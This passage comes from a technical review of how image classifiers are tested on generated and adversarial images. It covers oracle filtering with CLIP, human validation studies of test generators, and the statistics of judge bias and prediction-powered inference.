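The adversarially trained network kept almost all its accuracy on images made to fool the ordinary network, but lost about a third of it on images made to fool itself. This is good evidence for tailoring the images to the tested network, since a fixed set made to fool the ordinary network would have made the adversarially trained one look almost perfectly robust. Images made to fool the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one nearly as well as images made for the ordinary one did, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that the images barely transfer between the two networks is true in only one direction.

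Comparing each network on its own images, FMR puts the adversarially trained one ahead by 66.18 to 57.79. Most of this lead comes from the division by clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 85.70%, against 95.38% for the ordinary one. Multiplying FMR by clean accuracy gives the PA:

ordinary network: 0.5779 × 95.38% = 55.1%

adversarially trained network: 0.6618 × 85.70% = 56.7%

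The two networks classified almost the same share of altered images correctly. The adversarially trained one got the higher FMR mainly because it did worse on ordinary images. FMR measures how much accuracy a network keeps, which is a reasonable thing to measure, but someone choosing a network for bad conditions would care more about PA.

For another pair of networks, the ranking depends on which network the test images were made to fool. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on greyscale images because their generated images often shift in colour. On images made to fool the colour network, the grey network had the higher FMR, 66.06 against 57.79. On images made to fool the grey network, the colour network had the higher FMR, 67.48 against 44.76. The grey network did worse on the images made to fool it than the colour network did on its own set, so ignoring colour gave no protection. The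 search seems to have changed the shapes of objects more when changing colours no longer worked.

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to robustness. A CIFAR-10 ResNet with 95.38% clean accuracy has an FMR of 54.17 in one experiment and about 57.8 in four others. In another trial, Zhang and colleagues started the search from images that already contained an attack too faint to see. They write that this barely affected the result, but FMR rose from 57.80 to 65.79, so the test became easier. A gap of a few points between two networks is therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs.

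### The transfer test

To check whether FMR is reliable, Zhang and colleagues also generated images with the gradient of one CIFAR-10 ResNet. They then tested eight other networks on the same images.

| Network | FMR | PA (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet used to make the images | 54.17 | 51.67 | 95.38 |
| Second ResNet, trained the same way | 59.25 | 56.09 | 94.67 |
| DenseNet | 64.17 | 60.48 | 94.26 |
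| SimpleDLA | 66.16 | 61.03 | 92.25 |
| GoogLeNet | 66.38 | 61.10 | 92.06 |
| PreActResNet | 67.25 | 61.14 | 90.91 |
| EfficientNet | 68.48 | 62.57 | 91.37 |
| MobileNet | 68.72 | 62.97 | 91.63 |
| VGG | 70.57 | 66.01 | 93.54 |

The original ResNet lost 44 points of accuracy on the images, and the other networks lost between 28 and 39, so most of the difficulty carried over to them. The transfer test can't show whether this is because the networks share weaknesses or because some images no longer match their labels, in which case every network would fail on them.

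Zhang and colleagues cite the strong correlation between FMR and PA across the nine networks as support for FMR. But FMR is PA divided by clean accuracy, which ranges only from 90.91% to 95.38%. Dividing the PA scores by such similar numbers hardly changes their order, so the two measures would give similar rankings here even if FMR were a poor guide to robustness. A more informative check would be to score each network on its own images and compare the resulting ranking with one from a shared set with trustworthy labels.

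They also point to VGG, which has middling clean accuracy but the highest FMR, as a sign that more accurate networks are not always more robust. But the images were aimed at a ResNet, so VGG may just be the network least affected by a ResNet's weaknesses. The second ResNet, with the same design and training as the first, had the second-lowest score despite its second-highest clean accuracy.

### The primate images

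The clearest case of an oracle distorting a score is the primate class in the nine-class version of ImageNet, where CLIP rejected about half of the altered images once the step size rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The published percentages fit 150 photographs per class, which makes it possible to recover the number of images behind each large-step score:

| Class | Accepted out of 150 (large steps) | Of these, classified correctly | FMR, large steps | FMR, small steps |
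|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 143 | 24 | 17.98 | 18.09 |
| Cat | 141 | 43 | 31.55 | 28.60 |
| Frog | 121 | 21 | 20.34 | 20.72 |
| Turtle | 118 | 29 | 29.03 | 24.80 |
| Bird | 144 | 37 | 28.13 | 27.68 |
| Primate | 72 | 43 | 62.21 | 27.11 |
| Fish | 115 | 49 | 45.33 | 25.13 |
| Crab | 131 | 25 | 19.87 | 19.15 |
| Insect | 117 | 37 | 33.88 | 23.16 |

With large steps, the network classified 43 of the 72 accepted primates correctly. With small steps, it got about 39 of 150 right. The number of correct answers hardly changed, but the score more than doubled because CLIP had removed 78 images from the count.

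The correct primate score depends on those 78 images. If all of them still showed recognisable primates, the FMR would be about 30 if the network failed on every one and 84 if it recognised every one. If none of them still showed a primate, 62.21 is correct. The small-step result suggests that the correct score is at the low end of this range, though the two step sizes produce different images.

If CLIP's training data are the cause, as Zhang and colleagues think, CLIP's weakness inflates the tested network's score, because the images CLIP keeps are easy for both models. The pattern is weaker for fish and insects. It is absent for frogs, where CLIP rejected 29 images and the score did not change. Rejections inflate a score only when the rejected images are harder for the tested network than the rest.

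A tester who saw only the final scores might conclude that the network handles restyled primates well and needs more work on dogs. The validation rate for each class should appear next to the score so that testers can notice the problem. An average rate across classes would hide it, because more than four fifths of all the images passed.

Zhang and colleagues recommend small steps as the remedy and describe the resulting 100% validation rate as a sign that every image kept its label. But almost any working classifier would accept such a small first change, and an oracle too lenient to reject bad images would also produce a 100% rate. A tester could check for leniency by including some images that people agree have lost their label and counting how many the oracle rejects.

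Small steps do not remove the oracle's weakness either. A photograph counts as accepted in the rate once any altered version passes, but the search can still end at a later step. If CLIP stops accepting altered primates after 15 steps and altered dogs after 40, the primates in the final set will be less altered, and therefore easier to classify, even though the rate is 100% for both. This may be one reason why primates still scored higher than dogs, 27.11 against 18.09. The average number of steps per class would show whether this happened.

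Zhang and colleagues defend the method by arguing that the oracle is so much stronger than the tested networks that images easy for the oracle are still hard enough to test them. The low scores support this argument for the networks of the time, but it weakens as the tested models approach the oracle's ability.

### One oracle throughout

Zhang and colleagues varied the generator and the step size, but did not compare one oracle with another. The choice of oracle matters because, of two equally accurate networks, the one that shares more of the oracle's mistakes gets the higher score. Suppose an alteration fools both the tested network and two of the oracle's three models. The oracle rejects the image, so the network's mistake doesn't count. If the alteration fools only the tested network, the image stays in the test and the mistake counts.

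This could account for part of Swin's lead over ResNet50. Swin is a transformer, and so are the image networks of CLIP and CoCa, which have two of the three votes. The third vote comes from a ConvNeXt, a design that was also tested. It is unknown whether any of these pairs share enough mistakes to change the ranking, but repeating the test with different oracles would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of oracle.

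A much simpler test gives some idea of how much the choice of evaluator can matter. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluates a method for guiding image generators towards a requested result, using a classifier to check the output. The same ImageNet pictures scored 71.8% with a ResNet-50 as the checker, 75.5% with a ConvNeXt, and 75.8% with DeiT, a transformer. On CIFAR-10, the scores from three checkers were within one point of each other. A four-point spread is too small to account for the gap between ResNet50 and Swin, but large enough to account for the differences among the weaker methods in the FMR ranking. The effect on FMR could also be larger, because there the oracle determines which images the test contains as well as when the search stops.

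### Attacks on CLIP and inherited bias

An oracle is a poor safeguard if attackers can fool it, so Zhang and colleagues compared how CLIP and XCiT-L12, a transformer trained to resist attacks, perform under direct attack. After 40 steps, XCiT gave more probability to the attacker's chosen class (0.31) than to the correct one (0.26). CLIP still gave more to the correct class (0.40) than to the attacker's (0.14), but this had reversed by step 80. They conclude that CLIP is more robust than XCiT. However, the comparison covers only one pair of classes, and before the attack began, XCiT already gave the attacker's class 14 times as much probability as CLIP did.

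The paper suggests protecting CLIP by keeping its weights secret and masking its gradients, which attackers need for a direct attack. But the experiments used a publicly available copy of CLIP, so anyone could download the same model and prepare images to fool it. Taking a majority vote among several models is a more practical protection, and the paper also gives a statistical argument for using several models.

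Adversarial training can make the oracle itself more resistant to attacks, but *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a review of such defences, warns that it can also weaken the zero-shot ability of models that link images and text. That ability is the reason for choosing CLIP as an oracle. Zhang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by leaving CLIP unchanged and adding the attack-resistant ConvNeXt beside it, although ConvNeXt has only one of the three votes.

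Zhang and colleagues also warn that if developers use the score as a target, their models may take on the gaps and assumptions in CLIP's training data. They cite studies of stereotypes in models that link images and text, and say the societal bias of large models is still unclear. They do not measure whether such bias affects their scores, but the primate result suggests how it could. If an oracle recognises some groups of people or some regions' household objects less reliably, its filter would remove the harder images of them, and a classifier would look better on those groups than it is. Zhang and colleagues propose adding specialised models for fields such as medical imaging, where general models may know too little.

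### Unnatural images without a human check

In an appendix on the realism of their images, Zhang and colleagues concede that people could interpret the results more easily if the images looked more natural. They defend using unnatural images by citing work in which training on partly masked photographs made networks more robust.

That comparison supports using strange images in training, where a few wrong labels may do little harm, but in a test every wrong label can cause a correct answer to be recorded as a failure. One example, made while testing the DeepAugment network, has a skin texture like a chicken's. The network made a mistake if people can still recognise the original object, but if they can't, its answer may be as good as the label. The appendix reports no human check of how often each case occurs.

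## Human checks of generated test images

Zhang and colleagues relied on three models to check their FMR images. Other researchers have shown generated test images to people, whose answers help estimate how many of the reported failures are real.

People can separately judge whether a generated test image is valid, meaning that they recognise it as belonging to the task, and whether it still matches its original label. If a generator turns a handwritten 5 into a clear 6, the image is valid but no longer matches its original label. If the classifier then reads it as a 6, the test wrongly counts this as a failure.

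### Validators based on reconstruction error

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared people's verdicts with those of two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. Riccio and Tonella trained the autoencoders on the same images as the classifiers under test. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the mismatch between an image and its rebuilt copy, the reconstruction error, indicates how unusual the image is. In its simplest form, the validator accepts an image x if:

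error(x, D(E(x))) ≤ t

Here E compresses the image, D rebuilds it, and t is a threshold. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images and sets t so that only a chosen share of ordinary images, 0.01% in this study, would have errors above it.

DAIV, introduced in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021), also accounts for the network's uncertainty about each rebuilt pixel. It needs a second set of images from outside the task, and sets the threshold where it best separates these from the training images. Riccio and Tonella used pictures of clothing as the second set for handwritten digits, and celebrity portraits for ImageNet.

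Neither validator looks at the label. A perfect 6 made from a 5 passes both.

### Five generators and 220 assessors

The five generators in the study all search for images that a classifier gets wrong. DeepXplore changes pixels directly with patches and lighting effects, and DLFuzz does so with faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the numbers inside a generative model, where a small change can change much of the image. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves and moves their control points.

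Each generator produced 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 100 of house numbers (SVHN), all starting from a 5. Every generator except DeepJanus, which cannot represent complex photographs, also produced 20 ImageNet images, starting from images of pizza. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two of them assessed each image. For digits, the workers chose the digit they saw or answered that there was none. For ImageNet, they chose between pizza, the classifier's prediction, another real object and no real object.

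All figures in the table are percentages. "Valid" is a share of the images on which the two workers agreed, and "label kept" is a share of the valid images.

| Dataset | Generator | DAIV accepts | SelfOracle accepts | Workers agree | Valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 93 | 81 | 92 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 58 |
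| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 54 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 68 | 77 | 79 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 73 | 96 | 50 |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 74 | 90 | 9 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 75 | 81 | 46 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 76 | 61 | 9 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 |
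| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 83 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people judged most of the images valid, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them 88% of the time.

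The validators were poor at separating valid images from invalid ones. Of the 95 images that the workers agreed were invalid, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29. DAIV also rejected 216 valid images, and SelfOracle rejected 107. Most of DAIV's correct rejections and all of SelfOracle's were house numbers made by DeepJanus, but the two validators rejected nearly every image in that group.

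These errors arise because an autoencoder measures how closely the pixels resemble its training data, while people look at what the picture shows. DeepXplore often turned the black background of MNIST digits grey, so the validators rejected most of its readable digits. However, the validators accepted all 18 of its digits that the workers called invalid. DeepJanus drew house numbers in black and white, unlike the colour photographs in SVHN, but people still recognised a digit in 61% of its images.

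On ImageNet, both validators accepted every generated image because the dataset is so varied that the autoencoders learned to rebuild almost any pattern. But people found only 60% of Sinvad's images valid, and some were incoherent patchworks of realistic detail. The 60% figure is based on ten images, six valid and four invalid, and excludes another ten on which the workers disagreed. Depending on how those are counted, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

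### Recognisable images with the wrong label

Images that no longer showed the original digit were a bigger problem than invalid images. On house numbers, people found 81% of the images valid on average, but only about 38% of the valid ones still showed a 5. For Sinvad and DeepJanus, the share was 9%. Since 90% of Sinvad's images were valid, only about 8% of its reported failures on house numbers were real.

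Sinvad keeps changing an image until the classifier's answer changes. If the classifier is accurate, the easiest way to do that may be to turn a 5 into another digit. DLFuzz adds faint noise, which rarely turns one digit into another, and this is consistent with 99% of its handwritten digits keeping their labels. Only 50% of its house-number images did, where the pictures are small and hard to read to begin with.

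Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did badly because it lets the generative model's internal values leave the range seen in training. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) gives some support for tighter limits on these values. Assessors approved 11 of 25 generated MNIST images (44%) without them, and 80% at the best setting. The assessors answered one yes-or-no question about whether an image was a valid example of its original class, which covers both validity and label preservation.

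The percentages from the 2022 study come from too limited a sample to serve as general error rates for these generators. The study used only one starting class per dataset, and a 5 may be easier to turn into another digit than a 1 is. It used 20 ImageNet images per generator, so one image changes the result by five percentage points or more. It also discarded disagreements, which removed about a quarter of the house numbers, probably including many of the hardest to read.

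### One search, three kinds of generative model

The five generators also used different search methods, so the study's results don't show whether a bad image came from the search or from the generative model. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used the same search with three kinds of generative model: variational autoencoders; generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real; and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion.

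For each task and model, the search started from up to 100 generated images that the classifier labeled correctly. It made 25 variants of the numbers behind an image, kept the ten that came closest to fooling the classifier, then recombined and altered them. It stopped at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds. It kept the numbers within the range seen in training, the safeguard that Sinvad lacked. Two Mechanical Turk workers assessed each misclassified image, and 364 workers took part in total.

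Each cell below gives three counts for the larger of two step sizes: reported failures, those that both workers found valid, and those that also kept their label.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
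| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

In total, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 reported failures, or 33%. These percentages count disputed images as not valid, while Riccio and Tonella excluded them, so the two studies' validity rates are not directly comparable. Counting disputed images as not valid would lower Sinvad's validity on house numbers from 90% to 67%.

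The best generative model depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, 62% of the diffusion model's images were valid and 69% of those kept their label, compared with 32% and 23% for the GAN. On handwritten digits, the diffusion model did worst, at 40% and 34%. The autoencoder had good percentages on ImageNet, but from very few images, because it generated only 14 teddy bears that the classifier recognised in the first place.

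Results also varied by class. The diffusion model kept the label on 86% of its valid pizza images but only 56% of its valid teddy bear images, so a study that tested only pizza would have overstated how often the model keeps the label.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make images less valid. That holds for many of the combinations, but for the diffusion model on house numbers, real failures fell from 15 of 66 with small steps to 4 of 95 with large ones.

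### Why bad images collect among the failures

Even when most generated images are good, many of the failures found with them can be false. *DILLEMA* (2025) alters images with language and diffusion models. People judged that 299 of 300 generated ImageNet pictures had kept their label, but they found only 82.7% valid among the pictures that a ResNet18 classifier got wrong. As with ImageNet-D, selecting the failures also selects the bad pictures. If one in 300 is the true rate of lost labels, ResNet18 must have failed on only about 2% of pictures for both figures to hold. Differences between the samples or questions may therefore explain part of the gap.

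Invalid images make up a larger share of reported failures as the tested model improves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated images have lost their label, and every model is counted as failing on all 50. A model that gets 20% of the other 950 wrong has 190 real failures out of 240 reported, or 79%. A model that gets only 2% wrong has 19 real failures out of 69, or 28%. Riccio and Tonella also cite an earlier study of their own in which images made to fool a high-quality classifier were more likely to be invalid than images made to fool a poor one. The share of invalid images measured with an old classifier may therefore be too low for a new one.

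### Validators that recognise content

Autoencoders fail because they don't recognise what an image shows, so newer methods use models that do. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) uses a language model to add details to a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and an image generator to draw the result. An object detector, OWL-ViT, must then find the labelled object in the picture. To test the detector, seven people looked at 699 pictures made without this check, about 100 each.

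The detector and the people agreed on 521 pictures, or 75%. The detector rejected 99 that contained the object and accepted 79 that did not. Sivakumar and colleagues summarise the result as 84%, which they call recall in one place and precision in another. Only precision is plausible, because a recall of 84% would mean that the detector had correctly rejected almost no pictures. If 84% is the precision, about 74% of the pictures contained the object before filtering and 84% afterwards, and the detector accepted more than 40% of the pictures without it.

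Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that the detector is a suitable substitute for human checks. But about one in six of the pictures it accepted lacked the object they were supposed to show. Their method then selects the accepted picture that is hardest for a classifier, which makes it more likely to select one without the object. Only one person checked each picture, so some of the disagreements with the detector may be human mistakes.

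In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) asked three general vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether edited street scenes showed convincing fog, rain, snow or night without altering the scene. The models also judged real photographs taken in those conditions and rejected some of them. For most conditions, pictures from the best image editors passed at least as often as the real photographs. Since an edited picture cannot be more authentic than a photograph, the models may have favoured pictures that look typical of rain or fog. Ruck and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgements to future work.

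*DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison so far. It trained a validator on the human verdicts from Riccio and Tonella's study and compared it with six others, including autoencoders and multimodal language models. The new validator agreed with people most often on all three datasets, and its accuracy was up to 14% higher than that of the best alternative. It had an advantage because it learned from the same group of workers whose verdicts served as the reference, while the language models worked from a written definition of validity. Still, a general model's ability to recognise objects did not make it the best judge of which test images people accept.

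Training on human verdicts requires labelled images, but a program can select the ones most worth labelling. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 97% with this approach, at least 12.9% better than two earlier validators given the same amount of human work. As with the autoencoders, how impressive that accuracy is depends on the share of invalid images.

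Duan and colleagues also used VLTest's judge, which sees the original example and its answer, to check what VQGAN does to a picture before any deliberate change. According to the judge, compressing and rebuilding the picture alone changed the correct answer in 2% to 6% of their examples. The judge agreed with people on 95.6% of a sample of 90. The FMR search also starts by passing every photograph through VQGAN, although class names are less sensitive to small changes than questions about colours and counts.

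### When people disagree

A study with two assessors and no tiebreaker can estimate how many failures are real, but only among images that people find clear. Duan and colleagues used a tiebreaker and rejected an image if no two people agreed. Before the tiebreak, their assessors' agreement on whether the correct answer had changed was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). The assessors decided on the correct answer before seeing the tested model's answer, so it could not sway them.

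Other studies treat assessors' uncertainty as a result. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) lets people answer "Unsure" and reports the share of images marked this way as an ambiguity score. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) collected at least 20 responses for each of 144 test cases, with people either drawing boxes around the requested objects or rejecting the case as unclear. The 2,976 assessments cost about €124 in wages, so cost is a weak reason to use only two assessors when checking a sample.

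Using more assessors gives a better estimate of how people's answers split, but it can't always establish a correct answer. If 11 of 20 people read a digit as a 5 and nine read it as a 6, a majority vote counts a model's answer of "6" as a failure, although almost half of the people also answered "6". People can also disagree because an image exceeds their abilities. A human check would have removed some of the LAION-C images that the best model recognised and the students did not.

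If people check only the reported failures, they also miss images whose correct label has changed but which the classifier still gives its old answer. These images count as successes, so people would have to check a sample of the successes too in order to correct a model's overall accuracy.

A generated image can have more than one correct label. Sivakumar and colleagues' captions often add a second object, and this kind of edit lowered accuracy the most. The six classifiers they used for selection agreed most often on a hot-air balloon as the addition that made a picture hardest. ImageNet has a class for balloons, so a classifier that answers "balloon" may be naming something plainly in the picture. Their survey let people report seeing both the labelled object and the one the model named, but the accuracy scores count only the labelled object as correct.

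## How an oracle's errors distort scores, and what true labels can repair

An oracle's mistakes can lower a perfect model's score and rank a worse model above it. People can correct much of this distortion by checking a random sample of the oracle's answers, but there is a statistical limit to how many human labels an oracle can save.

### The highest score a perfect model can reach

If an oracle labels 90% of the test items correctly, a perfect model scores 90% against its labels and a copy of the oracle scores 100%. For other models, the score depends on which items they get wrong. Suppose the task has two classes and a model is right on 95 of 100 items. If its five mistakes are all on items the oracle also gets wrong, the two agree on those five and on the 90 that both get right, so the model scores 95%. If its mistakes are all on other items, it disagrees with the oracle on 15 items and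 scores 85%.

A filtering oracle also puts a ceiling on the score. Suppose a generator alters 100 photographs and 80 of the results keep their label. The oracle accepts 70 of those 80, and also 10 of the 20 that lost their label. A perfect model names what each accepted image really shows, so its answer matches the label on 70 of the 80 accepted images:

perfect model's score = 70 / 80 = 87.5%

The oracle scores 100%, as a filtering oracle always does on the images it accepts. Yet it was wrong about at least 20 of the 100 images, since it rejected 10 good ones and accepted 10 bad ones.

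The ceiling depends only on the accepted images. In Sivakumar and colleagues' test of an object detector, about one in six accepted pictures lacked the labelled object, so a perfect classifier would score about 84% on them. Wrongly rejected images don't change the ceiling, but failures on them go uncounted. In the example, a model that fails only on the 10 good images the oracle rejected gets the same 87.5% as the perfect model.

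If people check the accepted images and remove the 10 with wrong labels, the scores of both the perfect model and the other model rise to 100%. To tell the models apart, people would also have to check the rejected images, so testers need to keep them.

### Judge bias

When the oracle grades answers as right or wrong, two error rates determine the distortion. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define judge bias as the average score a model gets from the judge minus its true average score:

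judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Here b is the share of the model's answers that are right, p is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and q is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Wrong answers that the judge passes raise the score (the first term), and right answers that it rejects lower it (the second term).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right on 50 of 100 questions, this judge passes 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, for a score of 60%, which is ten points too high. If a model is right on 90, the judge passes 81 right answers and 3 wrong ones, for a score of 84%, which is six points too low.

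The gap between the two models shrinks from 40 points to 24, but their order stays the same. This holds whenever p and q are the same for every model and the judge is better than chance. Such a judge can change the order only if its error rates differ between models.

### How a better model can rank lower

Such differences arise easily when the oracle supplies the answer key. For example, an oracle might be right on 80 of 100 items that each have two possible answers. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more, while Model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more.

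| | True score | Score against the oracle | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 | +10 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 | −10 |

Model A agrees with the oracle on the 80 items they both get right and on the 15 they both get wrong. Model B shares only 5 of the oracle's mistakes. A model loses a point for each of the oracle's mistakes it avoids, so the better model ranks lower. In the formula, q is zero for both models because the oracle passes every wrong answer they give, but p is 94% for model A and 84% for model B.

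Dorner and colleagues prove that on two-class tasks the ranking reverses completely if every tested model is right wherever the oracle is right. They cite earlier research in which better classifiers came close to this pattern. With more than two classes, a model and the oracle can both be wrong and still disagree. Each model in the example would then score 80 plus the number of items on which it makes the same mistake as the oracle. If neither model did so, both would score 80, and the test could not distinguish them.

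Dorner and colleagues tested this on real questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models with 57 subjects. In one trial, GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, supplied the answer key. The tested models were Claude Sonnet and simulated versions of it, made by correcting more and more of its wrong answers. GPT-4's key badly distorted their ranking. In a more realistic trial, Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the key for the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The ranking again changed heavily but did not completely reverse.

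A much less accurate judge did better, preserving the ranking almost perfectly. It gave the correct label 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong label at random. With four options per question, a model that is right 80% of the time would score about 51% with such a judge, and one that is right 90% of the time would score about 55%. These scores are far too low, but they rise with true accuracy because the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes. The gap between the two scores is small, so the test needs many questions to detect it.

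### Why high agreement is not enough

People often justify a model judge by its agreement rate, the share of its verdicts that match the true ones. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, model judges agreed with experts about 85% of the time. But an agreement rate doesn't show the direction of the judge's errors.

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90% of each model's answers. Model A is right 80% of the time, and the judge's only errors are passing wrong answers, so A scores 90%. Model B is right 88% of the time, and the judge's only errors are rejecting right answers, so B scores 78%. In general, if the agreement rate is r, the bias in a model's score can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 points when r is 85%. The best models often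 differ by a few points, and r would have to exceed 99% for both models to guarantee the order of two that are two points apart. This is a worst case, and real biases may be much smaller, but finding out requires measuring them.

A judge can have a high agreement rate even if its verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes 95% of its answers at random agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time. The judge's average score for the model is also exactly right, but nobody could know that without checking it against true labels.

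Dorner and colleagues therefore suggest reporting balanced agreement, the average of p and q. The random judge has a p of 95% and a q of 5%, so its balanced agreement is 50%, which is chance level.

### Correcting many oracle scores with a few true labels

If people check a random sample of a model's answers, they can measure the judge's bias on that sample and subtract it from the judge's score on the rest. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The estimate of the true score is:

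estimate = H + λ(Z − z)

H is the average true score on the answers that people checked, and z is the judge's average score on the same answers. Z is the judge's average score on a much larger set that nobody checked. The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. The basic method uses λ = 1, while λ = 0 ignores the judge.

For example, suppose people check 200 answers and find that 150, or 75%, are right. The judge passes 164 of the same 200, or 82%, so its pass rate is seven points too high. On 10,000 other answers, it passes 80%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 75 + (80 − 82) = 73%.

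The estimate is unbiased (right on average over repeated samples) however bad the judge is, as long as the checked answers are a random sample of the tested model's own answers and the human labels are correct. A good judge makes the estimate more precise. With 200 human labels alone, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 3.1 percentage points. If the judge and the people disagree on 30 of the 200 answers, PPI with λ = 1 lowers it to 2.7, about the same as using 250 human labels alone. With the best weight, here λ ≈ 0.64, PPI with 200 labels is as precise as almost 300 human labels alone.

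The largest possible saving follows from the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error. Let s be the true score of an answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong), j the judge's score, and n the number of answers that people checked. With unlimited judge scores, Z is known exactly, and the variance is:

[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, j) + λ² Var(j)] / n

The covariance, Cov(s, j), measures how strongly the two scores rise and fall together. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(s, j) / Var(j), and it then equals:

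(1 − r²) Var(s) / n

From here on, r is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's. Without the judge, the variance would be Var(s) / n. The judge therefore multiplies the value of each human label by:

1 / (1 − r²)

If judge scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human labels, each human label is worth 1.33 labels used alone. At 0.7 it is worth almost 2, and at 0.9 about 5.3. Unless the correlation is perfect, this factor is finite, so no number of judge scores can replace the human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail scores and random sampling, no unbiased method can beat this factor if it uses only the scores.

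### The factor-two limit

The correlation is low when a new model may be better than any existing one, which is when testers would most like to use a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers, then r² is at most one half and the factor is at most two.

If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it tests, at least half of the answers it rejects are right. Suppose the model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the judge is mistaken about at least 10 of the 100. Each wrong answer that the judge accepts is a mistake by both. The model's other mistakes are the wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the judge's other mistakes are the right answers that it rejects. Because the judge makes at least as many mistakes in total, it rejects at least as many right answers as wrong ones.

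In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 correct ones. The 80 answers it passes are then all correct, so the only uncertainty is about the 20 it rejects, half of which are correct. Knowing the verdicts reduces the variance of the true score from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, a factor of 1.8. For a model that answers a share b of questions correctly, the same reasoning gives a factor of at most 2b, which approaches 2 only as b approaches 1.

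The limit also applies to image tests. The first version of CLIP labelled about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If a classifier labels 90% correctly, then on at least 14% of all the photographs the classifier is right and CLIP is wrong. CLIP would mark those correct answers as mistakes, and they would outnumber the classifier's real mistakes, which make up 10%. Using CLIP as a labeller would therefore reduce the number of human labels needed to measure the classifier's accuracy by less than half.

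A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the tested model can save more true labels. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI rises to 2/ε, so needing a tenth as many true labels requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes. This is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku. The limit also applies to human judges, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

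### Savings on MMLU and MT-Bench

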